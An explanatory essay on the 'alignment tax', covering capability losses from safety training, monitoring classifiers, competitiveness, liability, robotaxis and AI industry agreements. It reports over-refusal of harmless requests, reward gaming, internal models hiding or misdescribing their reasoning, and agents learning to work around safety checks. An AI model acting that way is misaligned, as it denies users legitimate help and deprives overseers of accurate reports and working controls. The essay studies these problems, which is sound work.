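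Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of its safety error is (−3, 4), and the gradient of its arithmetic error is (1, 0). A small step against the safety gradient, with step size η, changes the parameters by (3η, −4η). The safety error falls by about 3 × 3η + 4 × 4η, or 25η. The arithmetic error rises by 1 × 3η + 0 × (−4η), or 3η.

If training left the first parameter unchanged, the step would be (0, −4η). The arithmetic error would stay the same and the safety error would fall by 16η, so protecting arithmetic would reduce the safety progress in that step by 36%. Real models have billions of parameters and therefore many more directions that improve safety without affecting arithmetic. But the calculation holds only for small steps, and the method protects only skills whose gradients someone has measured.

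Sun, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this interference explains the whole tax. Poorly chosen training data and overcautious refusals can also lower scores.

### Reasoning lost to refusals

The largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, each for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Other researchers had built all three from the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

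They compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The last column is the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

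| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's score by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the resulting model gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen.

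Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, but that model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A loss in reasoning with no gain in safety is hard to reconcile with a fixed exchange rate between the two.

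Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence supports a narrower claim about how much reasoning ability is lost with a crude method, because they trained each model only on safety examples in this last stage, with no mathematics mixed in to preserve the earlier skill. Their count of harmful answers is also broad. For example, it includes correct replies to a request for a Spanish swear word.

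### Attempts to remove the tax

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the training examples. People or other models had written them, so a model that learned to refuse also learned to reason in an unfamiliar way. They therefore have the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or starts commenting on the instructions, they use the original.

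Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version lowered it only to 48.7%. The original examples raised the model's safety score from 38.3% to 99.5%, and the rewritten ones raised it to 96.3%. Rewriting thus prevented about three-quarters of the reasoning loss, with a slightly smaller gain in safety.

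It worked less well on the STAR-1 data set, where it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, so unfamiliar style can't be the whole cause. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. If the model already recognises harmful requests and only has to learn to refuse them, training on a thousand examples may do a lot of unnecessary damage.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues developed a method, OGPSA, to reduce the interference directly. It computes gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness from about 200 examples of each, then removes from every safety update the part that lies along those gradients, as in the two-parameter example. The gradients shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes them regularly. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after two stages of safety training. The average covers all six general tests, four of which have their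 own rows.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Recalling facts (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Coping with altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Average of six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

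The tax fell from 5.1 points to 1.9, although broad knowledge declined more than under ordinary training. For Llama3.1-8B, the tax fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. These averages are more informative than the headline result, a rise in Qwen's "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. That figure averages relative changes across safety and general tests, so about 86% of the rise comes from SimpleQA, where the share of questions answered correctly recovered from 0.5% to 3.0%.

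OGPSA also makes training longer. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. Training with the older remedy, which mixes in general examples, took more than four hours.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for assessing the danger of a request in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two agree, and offering something useful when it refuses. They call these rewards verifiable, but they used another language model, GPT-4o, to assign them. A program can check only the answers to the mathematics and programming tasks they mixed in.

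SAVeR² also corrects gradients, but more selectively than OGPSA. If the safety gradient in the two-parameter example were (3, 4), a safety step would also reduce the arithmetic error. OGPSA would still remove the part of the gradient that reduces this error. SAVeR² would keep it, because it removes a part only when that part does harm.

For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average of five general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. A difference that small could be noise, since solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by 0.7. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The DeepSeek model also lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which small gains on other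 tests partly offset in the average.

SAVeR²'s bigger drawback, which the general tests don't measure, is that it makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The original DeepSeek model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the version with the safety score of 92.8 refused 47.7%. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the figure fell to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and safety on two of the tests slipped from 99.0% to 96.1%. Their claim to have effectively eliminated the tax therefore holds for mathematics and general knowledge, but not for harmless requests that look dangerous.

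### Starting earlier

All of these methods add safety to a finished model, whereas alignment pretraining changes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the content about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

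They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. Because the documents described situations like those in the questions, the drop from 40% to 6% in scenarios without matching documents is more telling. The difference persisted after both models went through the same assistant training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were then 34% and 9%.

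The average score on seven capability tests was 49% without the documents and 45% with them. Adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, gave 47%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, which seems to understate the loss on some skills. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55%, not far above guessing. But each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they trained each only once and can't say how much of the difference is chance.

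The benefit also has limits. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long job. Tice and colleagues found that the extra documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on flawed code.

### Monitors, approvals and refusals

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but for monitoring every time someone uses the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen for attempts to get dangerous information, particularly about weapons, out of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that these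 drawbacks limited the system's practical use.

The newer version adds only about 1% to computation. It saves money by checking in two stages. A cheap probe reads activity that the model has already produced while answering, and it passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and the probe passes on a share f of conversations, then

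added cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the probe uses 0.5% as much computation as the model, and the second check uses 50%. If the probe flags one conversation in a hundred for the second check, the two together add 1% to the model's computation. If it flags one in ten, they add 5.5%, so most of the saving depends on the probe rarely raising false alarms.

In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That figure isn't comparable with the 22.3% for SAVeR², which comes from questions chosen because they look dangerous. Few people ask such questions on an ordinary day, but a toxicologist or a security engineer may ask them often, and an average over all users doesn't show how often the system refuses harmless queries from these specialists.

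Agents need another kind of check because they act as well as answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that its coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead and lets the safe ones through. Anthropic later made this the default on most of its plans.

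The approvals slowed work considerably. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. If auto mode caused the whole difference, approvals had been reducing those teams' output by a fifth. The true reduction may be smaller, because the busiest teams had the most reason to switch and more proposed changes don't always mean more useful work.

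The approvals also added little safety. Users accepted 97% of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, as reported on Hyrax, a software company's website, people caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only 5% after fifty or more requests. The classifier was both cheaper and safer in this test, although it still missed one dangerous command in nine.

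A classifier can also block legitimate work. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reports Anthropic's results on 10,000 real actions. The complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, and its quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. At those rates, a session of 200 actions would have about one false alarm with the complete system and 17 with the first stage alone.

Safety work also takes money and time before release. Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Alignment took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code. He warned that the time might not keep falling, since more capable models do work that people struggle to evaluate and will need new methods. In the experiments of *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models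 with at least 3 billion parameters, not counting the work of finding the failures to correct.

### When the tax is negative

Some alignment training makes a model more useful. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that such training severely reduced the performance of small models but produced "alignment bonuses" in those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The larger models improved on tasks given without examples and did as well as before on tasks given with a few. Models already specialised in code also became better programmers, presumably because they followed instructions better.

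Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A raw language model only continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Almost any training that makes it try to help will make it more useful.

These bonuses are real, but they don't contradict the losses that Huang and colleagues found, because the studies started with different kinds of model. The early studies began with raw text predictors, while most of the recent ones begin with models that already follow instructions, so training in refusal can add little usefulness. The 2022 Anthropic paper itself reports a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and Leike notes that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for the effect of content restrictions.

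SAVeR² raised general scores slightly, from 45.9 to 47.4 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4 to 73.8 in one with 14 billion. But it also included training in mathematics and programming, which may have offset a loss from the safety training. A fairer comparison would give the unsafe model the same mathematics and programming training.

Changing a model's values may also have smaller side effects than teaching it to refuse. *Thomson* (2026) reports that changing the values of two open models shifted their general capability by at most one point and reduced their refusals of unsafe requests by 0.8 points.

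### What small open models leave unknown

Most of these measurements come from open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The main exception is SAVeR², which its developers also applied to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, but the main results include no mathematics or programming test for it, and those are the skills that declined most elsewhere.

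Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to large ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* covers models with up to 72 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. Most recent frontier open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so it isn't obvious whether to compare total parameters or only those in use. Early Anthropic work suggests that larger models lose less performance. Yet with DirectRefusal, s1.1 lost about 31 points at 32 billion parameters and 39 at 7 billion, while rewriting the examples cut the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to 9. The two studies used somewhat different tests, but the training method seems to have mattered more than size.

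Outsiders can't measure how safety training changed the scores of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, because they would need a score from before the training and the companies sell only the finished model. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers and approvals are the best available for a frontier system, but they cover the overhead of checking a model, not what the model lost in training.

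The general tests also consist mostly of single questions, whereas agents carry out long jobs. Suppose safety training lowered an agent's success rate on each step from 99.9% to 99.4%. A test with a few hundred questions would probably not detect the change, but the agent's chance of finishing a hundred-step job would fall from 90% to 55%. Developers could check for this by running the same model on long jobs before and after its safety training.

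## Whether safe systems can compete with unsafe ones

A developer who gives up some performance for safety has to compete with rivals who gave up nothing. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, divided competitiveness into three parts. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive to the extent that it is available no later. A packing arm with a light curtain could perform nearly as well as a rival but cost much more, and its safety certification could delay it by two years.

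Whether performance, price or delay matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines an AI system that improves itself so fast that its owners gain power over everyone else. A project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose that race if it finished 100 days late. In an economy that slowly fills with AI agents over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of performance and cost spread furthest. In a long political struggle between powerful groups, each group needs the best advice it can get and cares little about the price. He offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. The market for packing arms is most like the economy that slowly fills with AI agents.

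A commenter on the post *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats performance and cost as a single measure, because developers can usually trade one for the other. For example, a model can perform better by using more computation to write four answers and keep the best. The date when a system is ready is harder to trade against either. According to another comment in the thread, some safety methods are well worked out but need huge amounts of computation, while others need little computation but years of cautious testing.

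Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits competitiveness into two parts from the developer's perspective. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a safe training method without losing that lead. For example, a team six months ahead could use a method that takes four extra months and still be ahead, but a one-month lead would be too short. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

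One of Hubinger's eleven proposals is imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the pair, and the cycle repeats. He thought this would probably be a competitive way to train a system for intellectual work but not for fine motor control, so it would suit a software agent better than a packing arm. He also noted that a safety inspection could make a method uncompetitive to train if the models rarely passed it.

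### Paying the tax or reducing it

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that people already know how to align or making other algorithms easier to align. A rule requiring a light curtain on every packing arm is an example of the first response, and a better sensor that stops the arm less often is an example of the second.

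*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) includes a diagram from a talk that separates an agent's alignment from its competence, and the researcher Rohin Shah notes in a comment that the tax applies only to alignment. A robot arm that drops brackets loses customers, so every seller has a reason to fix the dropping, even one who doesn't care about safety. A safe system is therefore at a disadvantage only when its seller spends money on good conduct that buyers won't pay for.

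### The pessimistic argument

The argument that unsafe systems will outcompete safe ones has three premises. The first is that making a system safe makes it perform worse, cost more or take longer to build. The second is that buyers choose on performance and price. The third is that much of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, so buyers give it little weight. If all three are true, unsafe systems sell better, and the makers of safe ones have to drop their precautions or leave the market. Kokotajlo describes a more general version, in which at least one unaligned AI gains an advantage by taking unethical shortcuts that aligned AIs won't.

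Suppose a factory can buy either of two robots. A completed task is worth 10 units, an ordinary failure loses 10, and serious harm, such as a crushed hand, loses 5,000.

| Per task | Unsafe robot | Safe robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 93% |
| Running cost | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of serious harm | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Value before serious harm | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Average cost of serious harm | 5.0 | 0.5 |
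| Value if the buyer bears all the harm | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Value if the buyer bears a tenth of it | 7.5 | 6.55 |

If the buyer bears all the harm, the safe robot is worth twice as much as the unsafe one. If she bears a tenth of it, the unsafe robot earns her 0.95 units more per task, while other people lose an extra 4.05. A buyer who compares only the figures in her own accounts would then choose the unsafe robot, even if she isn't callous.

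If s is the share of the harm that the buyer bears, the unsafe robot is worth 8 − 5s to her and the safe one 6.6 − 0.5s. The two are equal when

s = (8 − 6.6) / (5 − 0.5) = 1.4 / 4.5 = 31%

The numerator is the safe robot's disadvantage before harm is counted, and the denominator is the harm it prevents. Reducing the tax lowers the numerator, so the safe robot can compete even when the buyer bears a smaller share of the harm. Of the 1.4 units, 0.4 come from the lower success rate and 1 from the higher running cost. If engineers cut the running cost from 2 to 1.05, the two robots would be equally good for a buyer who bears only a tenth of the harm. If the running cost stays at 2, her share has to be raised above 31% for the safe robot to be the better choice.

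### Raising the buyer's share

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, directly shifts some of the loss to the buyer, but not all of it. Some injured people never sue, some can't prove what happened, and compensation may not cover the whole loss. If injured people succeed half the time and recover 60% of the loss, the buyer bears 30% on average, just too little to change her choice. Where the law requires proof of negligence, she may pay nothing as long as she took reasonable care. Strict liability removes that defence and raises her share.

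Even perfect courts can't collect money that an owner doesn't have. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. An owner with assets of 1,000 units pays at most a fifth of a harm that costs 5,000, so in the example this owner buys the unsafe robot.

The law can also place liability on the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Injured people can claim from its maker without proving negligence, though they must still show that the software was defective. If the maker of the unsafe robot had to pay for all the harm, it would need to charge about 5 units more per task. The price would then include the cost of the harm, so the buyer would take it into account even if she knew nothing about the accident rate.

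Insurance can help or hurt safe robots, depending on how the insurer sets premiums. A compulsory policy with a high enough limit solves Shavell's problem, because the insurer has the money that the owner lacks. If the insurer charges 5 units a task for the unsafe robot and 0.5 for the safe one, the buyer pays for the full difference in harm and chooses the safe robot. But if the insurer can't tell the robots apart and charges the same for both, the premium doesn't affect her choice, and the unsafe robot comes out 1.4 units ahead.

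An insurer can learn from experience to tell a safe robot from an unsafe one. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tasks without serious harm would show with 95% confidence that the safe robot's rate of such harm is at most 0.01%. At one task a minute, this takes a single robot about 63 eight-hour shifts, and a large fleet could do it in a day. Showing that the rate is a thousand times lower would take 30 million tasks, by which time the maker may have replaced the robot's control software several times.

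A legal minimum standard avoids the problem of measuring shares, because it takes the unsafe robot off the market. But the buyer may still not choose the safe one. If she bears a tenth of the harm and a human worker would earn her 7 units a task, she would have bought the unsafe robot without the standard, but with it she will keep the worker.

### What buyers can see

The second premise, that buyers choose on performance and price, may seem too cynical. Many buyers care about their workers and their reputation, and some would bear most of the harm from an unsafe robot themselves. Someone who buys a household robot for her own family, for example, has good reason to pay for safety.

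But caring about safety doesn't help a buyer who can't observe it. If she tries each robot on 500 tasks, the unsafe one has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of causing no serious harm. She can expect about 475 successes from it and 465 from the safe robot, so in most trials the unsafe robot would look as good or better. George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars leave the market.

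A seller can give buyers evidence that its robot is safe by guaranteeing to pay for all serious harm, because the guarantee would cost the safe robot's maker an average of 0.5 units a task and the other maker 5. A buyer who expects to bear most of the harm should find the guarantee attractive. A buyer who bears a tenth of it saves only 0.05 units a task from a guarantee on the safe robot, so the offer won't change her mind. Guarantees therefore work better when buyers don't know which robot is safe than when most of the harm falls on other people.

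### Spending only where the danger is

The first premise is that safety costs something. Some safety measures pay for themselves, as when training also makes a language model more helpful or an automatic check replaces constant approvals. Sellers with no interest in safety will adopt those measures too, so whether safe systems can compete depends on the measures that cost more than they return.

One proposal for making them cheaper is to spend heavily on only the few actions that could do great damage. A software agent might use an ordinary model for most of its work and a slow, heavily tested one before deleting a database. If a share f of actions costs m times as much as usual, then

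added cost = f × (m − 1)

Spending 20 times as much on 1% of actions adds 0.01 × 19, or 19%, to the total cost. Spending 100 times as much on one action in a thousand adds about 10%. Safety measures that would be far too expensive to apply to every action become affordable when applied to so few.

In the example, the 19% increase raises the unsafe robot's running cost from 1 to 1.19. Suppose the system recognises 90% of the dangerous actions and the extra care prevents 95% of the harm from those it recognises. Average harm then falls from 5 units a task to 0.725. A buyer would prefer this version to the unprotected robot if she bore more than 4.4% of the harm (0.19 / 4.275), far below the earlier threshold of 31%. This version is also worth more than the original safe robot after all harm is counted, at 7.1 units instead of 6.1.

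The result depends on the system recognising dangerous actions. If it recognises only half of them, harm falls to 2.6 units and total value falls to 5.2, less than the safe robot's. A buyer who bears a tenth of the harm would still choose this system, because it earns her 7.55 units compared with 6.55 for the safe robot, so cheap, partial protection could displace better protection.

Dangerous actions are easiest to recognize when the danger lies in the action itself, such as a payment or a deletion. They are harder to recognize when the danger depends on the surroundings, since a robot arm's swing is harmless in an empty room but dangerous when a technician is leaning in. Harm can also build up from many small steps that each look harmless, and a misaligned agent may learn which actions trigger the expensive check and work around them.

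Designers can make dangerous actions easier to recognize by confining them to a few places. Companies already do this when they give only a few employees direct access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. A fence around the one station in a factory where a robot arm could crush a hand has a similar effect. But for an agent that helps develop other AI systems, a large share of the work may be dangerous. If safety measures make 30% of its actions cost 20 times as much, the total cost rises by 570%.

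### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification, a safety measure that uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, has become much less expensive. A proof covers every permitted input, not just the ones someone tested. The drawback was the labour required, which came to about 20 person-years for seL4, the small core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test libraries with random inputs. The proofs show that each program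 exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system.

Verifying the libraries could help safe systems compete with unsafe ones. The libraries are open source, so one proof can benefit every company that uses them, and no rival gains an advantage by going without it. Verification also removes crashes, which buyers notice and dislike, so the added reliability may offset part of the cost.

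The proofs don't show whether a library does what its users want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do, and to modelling the world it runs in. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts are still needed, but their point holds for robots. Engineers could prove that a safety filter never lets the arm exceed the permitted speed at a given distance from a hand, but the arm can still injure the hand if the camera reports the wrong distance. The learned policy itself can't be checked this way, because nobody has a mathematical specification of "pack the brackets sensibly".

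### Robotaxis as a market test

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a real contest between an expensive approach to safety and a cheaper one. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Tesla's rely on cameras and carry much less equipment. A cheaper design isn't necessarily less safe, and the main dispute is over whether Tesla's is less safe than Waymo's.

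Tesla's cheaper design has not yet beaten Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week to October 18. Waymo averaged about 406,000 miles a week there, but that figure is from April to June, the latest quarter with published data. Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000.

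Miles driven are weak evidence about what buyers prefer. Waymo started years earlier, and each company's fleet size limits how many rides it can sell. Tesla is also growing quickly, with 30% more miles in Austin than a week before. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that the company has started using the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, though the writer doubts Tesla will catch up.

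Waymo is also trying to reduce its costs. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that about 300 of Waymo's new Ojai vehicles were in service by August. It describes them as more cost-effective than the converted Jaguars Waymo had relied on, but gives no price. Without reliable, comparable figures for vehicle costs, fares and crash rates at both companies, nobody can say how large Waymo's safety tax is or whether passengers pay it.

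Suppose extra sensors add $20,000 to the price of a car that drives 400,000 miles, or 5 cents a mile, and prevent 2.78 crashes per million miles, the gap between human drivers and Waymo in the insurers' study. By this rough calculation, the sensors pay for themselves if the average crash costs the company more than about $18,000. A rival whose cameras alone prevented most of those crashes would have much less to gain from the extra sensors.

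A robotaxi company also bears an unusually large share of the harm it causes. It owns the car, supplies the driver, keeps detailed recordings and has enough money to be worth suing. Regulators can also stop it from operating. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, accusing it of misrepresenting its safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Robotaxis are therefore a favourable case for safe systems, and the results may not apply to software agents whose victims can't tell which company's model harmed them.

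Date competitiveness, or whether safe systems can be ready as soon as unsafe ones, is also in dispute. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo called gradually improving a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", without naming Tesla. On this view, the cheaper approach only seems faster. Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim, and Tesla's recent driverless miles count somewhat against it.

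A company with a larger fleet can also prove its safety sooner. At the weekly rates above, Waymo would need about 16 months, and Tesla more than nine years, to drive the 275 million miles required to compare a new version of its software with human drivers' death rate. An early lead therefore lets a company gather the next round of safety evidence faster, if it uses the lead for that purpose.

### Pressure on AI companies

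The companies that build the most capable AI models compete heavily on release date, because a model that leads today may be ordinary within months. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the companies' unreleased models, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some fear executives will put profits first. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

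Some of the methods that make the models more capable also make them harder to control. Mills reports that reinforcement learning drives much of the progress but also makes models better at gaming their rewards. Her sources say the most advanced internal models have also hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. The alignment tax would be weaker performance for a company that gave up such methods, and delay for one that kept them but tested for longer.

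OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and gave the example of a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. The account relies on unnamed people and gives no figures for the delays or lost sales, so it shows that the pressure exists but not whether it usually outweighs safety.

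A company that keeps a model for internal use still faces competitive pressure. It can use the model to speed up its own research and build better products, so it gains from having the model early. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. Such limits appeal to a company under competitive pressure because it can wait three months without falling behind if its competitors have to wait too.

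### Duties that every rival shares

An example with two companies shows why companies might want a shared rule and still break it. Suppose they divide sales worth 100 units, and safety measures cost 10 for each company that adopts them. If both or neither adopt the measures, they split the sales evenly. If only one does, it keeps 30 and the other takes 70. If either sells an unsafe product, an accident follows and costs each company 15 in lost trust. The table gives one company's profit.

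| | Rival adopts the measures | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the measures | 40 | 5 |
| Company skips them | 55 | 35 |

Skipping the safety measures is more profitable for each company whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both adopted them, earning 40 units each instead of 35. A penalty of more than 30 for skipping makes adopting the measures more profitable whatever the rival does. A penalty between 15 and 30 works only if each company expects the other to comply. Independent audits support that expectation by letting each company see that the other is complying, and they also catch offenders.

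The White House Accord on Super Intelligence attempts to create such a shared duty ("super intelligence" here means AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

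The accord is voluntary, so its main penalty is damage to a company's reputation. In the example, a reputational loss of 20 units would be enough if both companies trusted the audits, but a loss of 5 would change nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which suggests a small penalty. The accord does leave room for federal legislation that could increase it.

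The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so European and American companies competing there face the same requirements. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

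A fine alone might not deter companies from skipping tests. If skipping a test raised a company's turnover by 5%, and most of that was profit, the company would still gain from it after a fine of 3% of turnover, even if it were certain to be caught. If the Commission caught only half of the offenders, the average fine per offender would be 1.5%. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, provided that companies believe the Commission would use it.

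The same safety duties burden small companies more than large ones. An audit that costs $5 million is 0.05% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year and 10% for one that sells $50 million. A rule meant to stop companies from competing by cutting safety could therefore also protect the largest from new rivals, unless it exempts small developers or scales the duties with a model's capability. The AI Act partly scales them by reserving its heaviest duties for models above a threshold, by default 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A company whose model is just below the threshold avoids those duties and can offer the model at a lower price. As training methods improve, such a model may become as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to cover.
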